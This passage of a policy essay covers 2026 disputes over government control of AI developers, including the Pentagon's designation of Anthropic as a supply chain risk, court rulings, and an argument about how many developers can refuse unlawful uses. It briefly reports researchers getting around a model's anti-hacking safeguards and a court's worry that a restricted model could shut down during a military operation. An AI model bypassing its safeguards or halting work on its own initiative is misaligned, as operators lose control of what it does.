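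Some critics on the left also doubt that public ownership is the right remedy. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) presents AI as a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power, whoever owns it. Meyerson (2026) recalls the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that any idiot can nationalise a company and the hard part is to socialise it. He also notes that the Trump administration has already made deals to partly own US Steel, Intel, Westinghouse and roughly 15 other companies. Thierer cites reports that senior officials have discussed taking shares in AI companies too.

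### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government can control AI companies without owning them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, after researchers at Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request.

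A longer dispute concerns what the armed forces may do with AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared its products a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

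Courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and both of the wider bans, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, as reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

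Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch" in Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the armed forces can't keep using old versions for ever. It also held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. The Pentagon's concern about a company and Davidson and colleagues' concern about a coup both start from the fact that whoever trains a model has power over everyone who relies on it.

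The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the government's terms and being labelled a security threat. If so, having several companies would not guarantee that any of them could refuse.

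Having more suppliers also makes a single refusal less effective. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but suppose a future government wanted help with an unlawful one, and each developer independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one developer would agree is 20 per cent with a sole developer and 67 per cent with five. But if one of the five agreed, courts, legislators and journalists could still use the others' comparable systems to uncover and oppose the plan, whereas they would have no comparable system if a sole developer agreed. And if a sole developer refused, the government would have a much stronger reason to take the company over, because there would be no competitor to switch to.

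Courts can restrain a government in such a dispute, but they work slowly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November, eight months after Hegseth's decision, the designation the appeals court had upheld was still in force.
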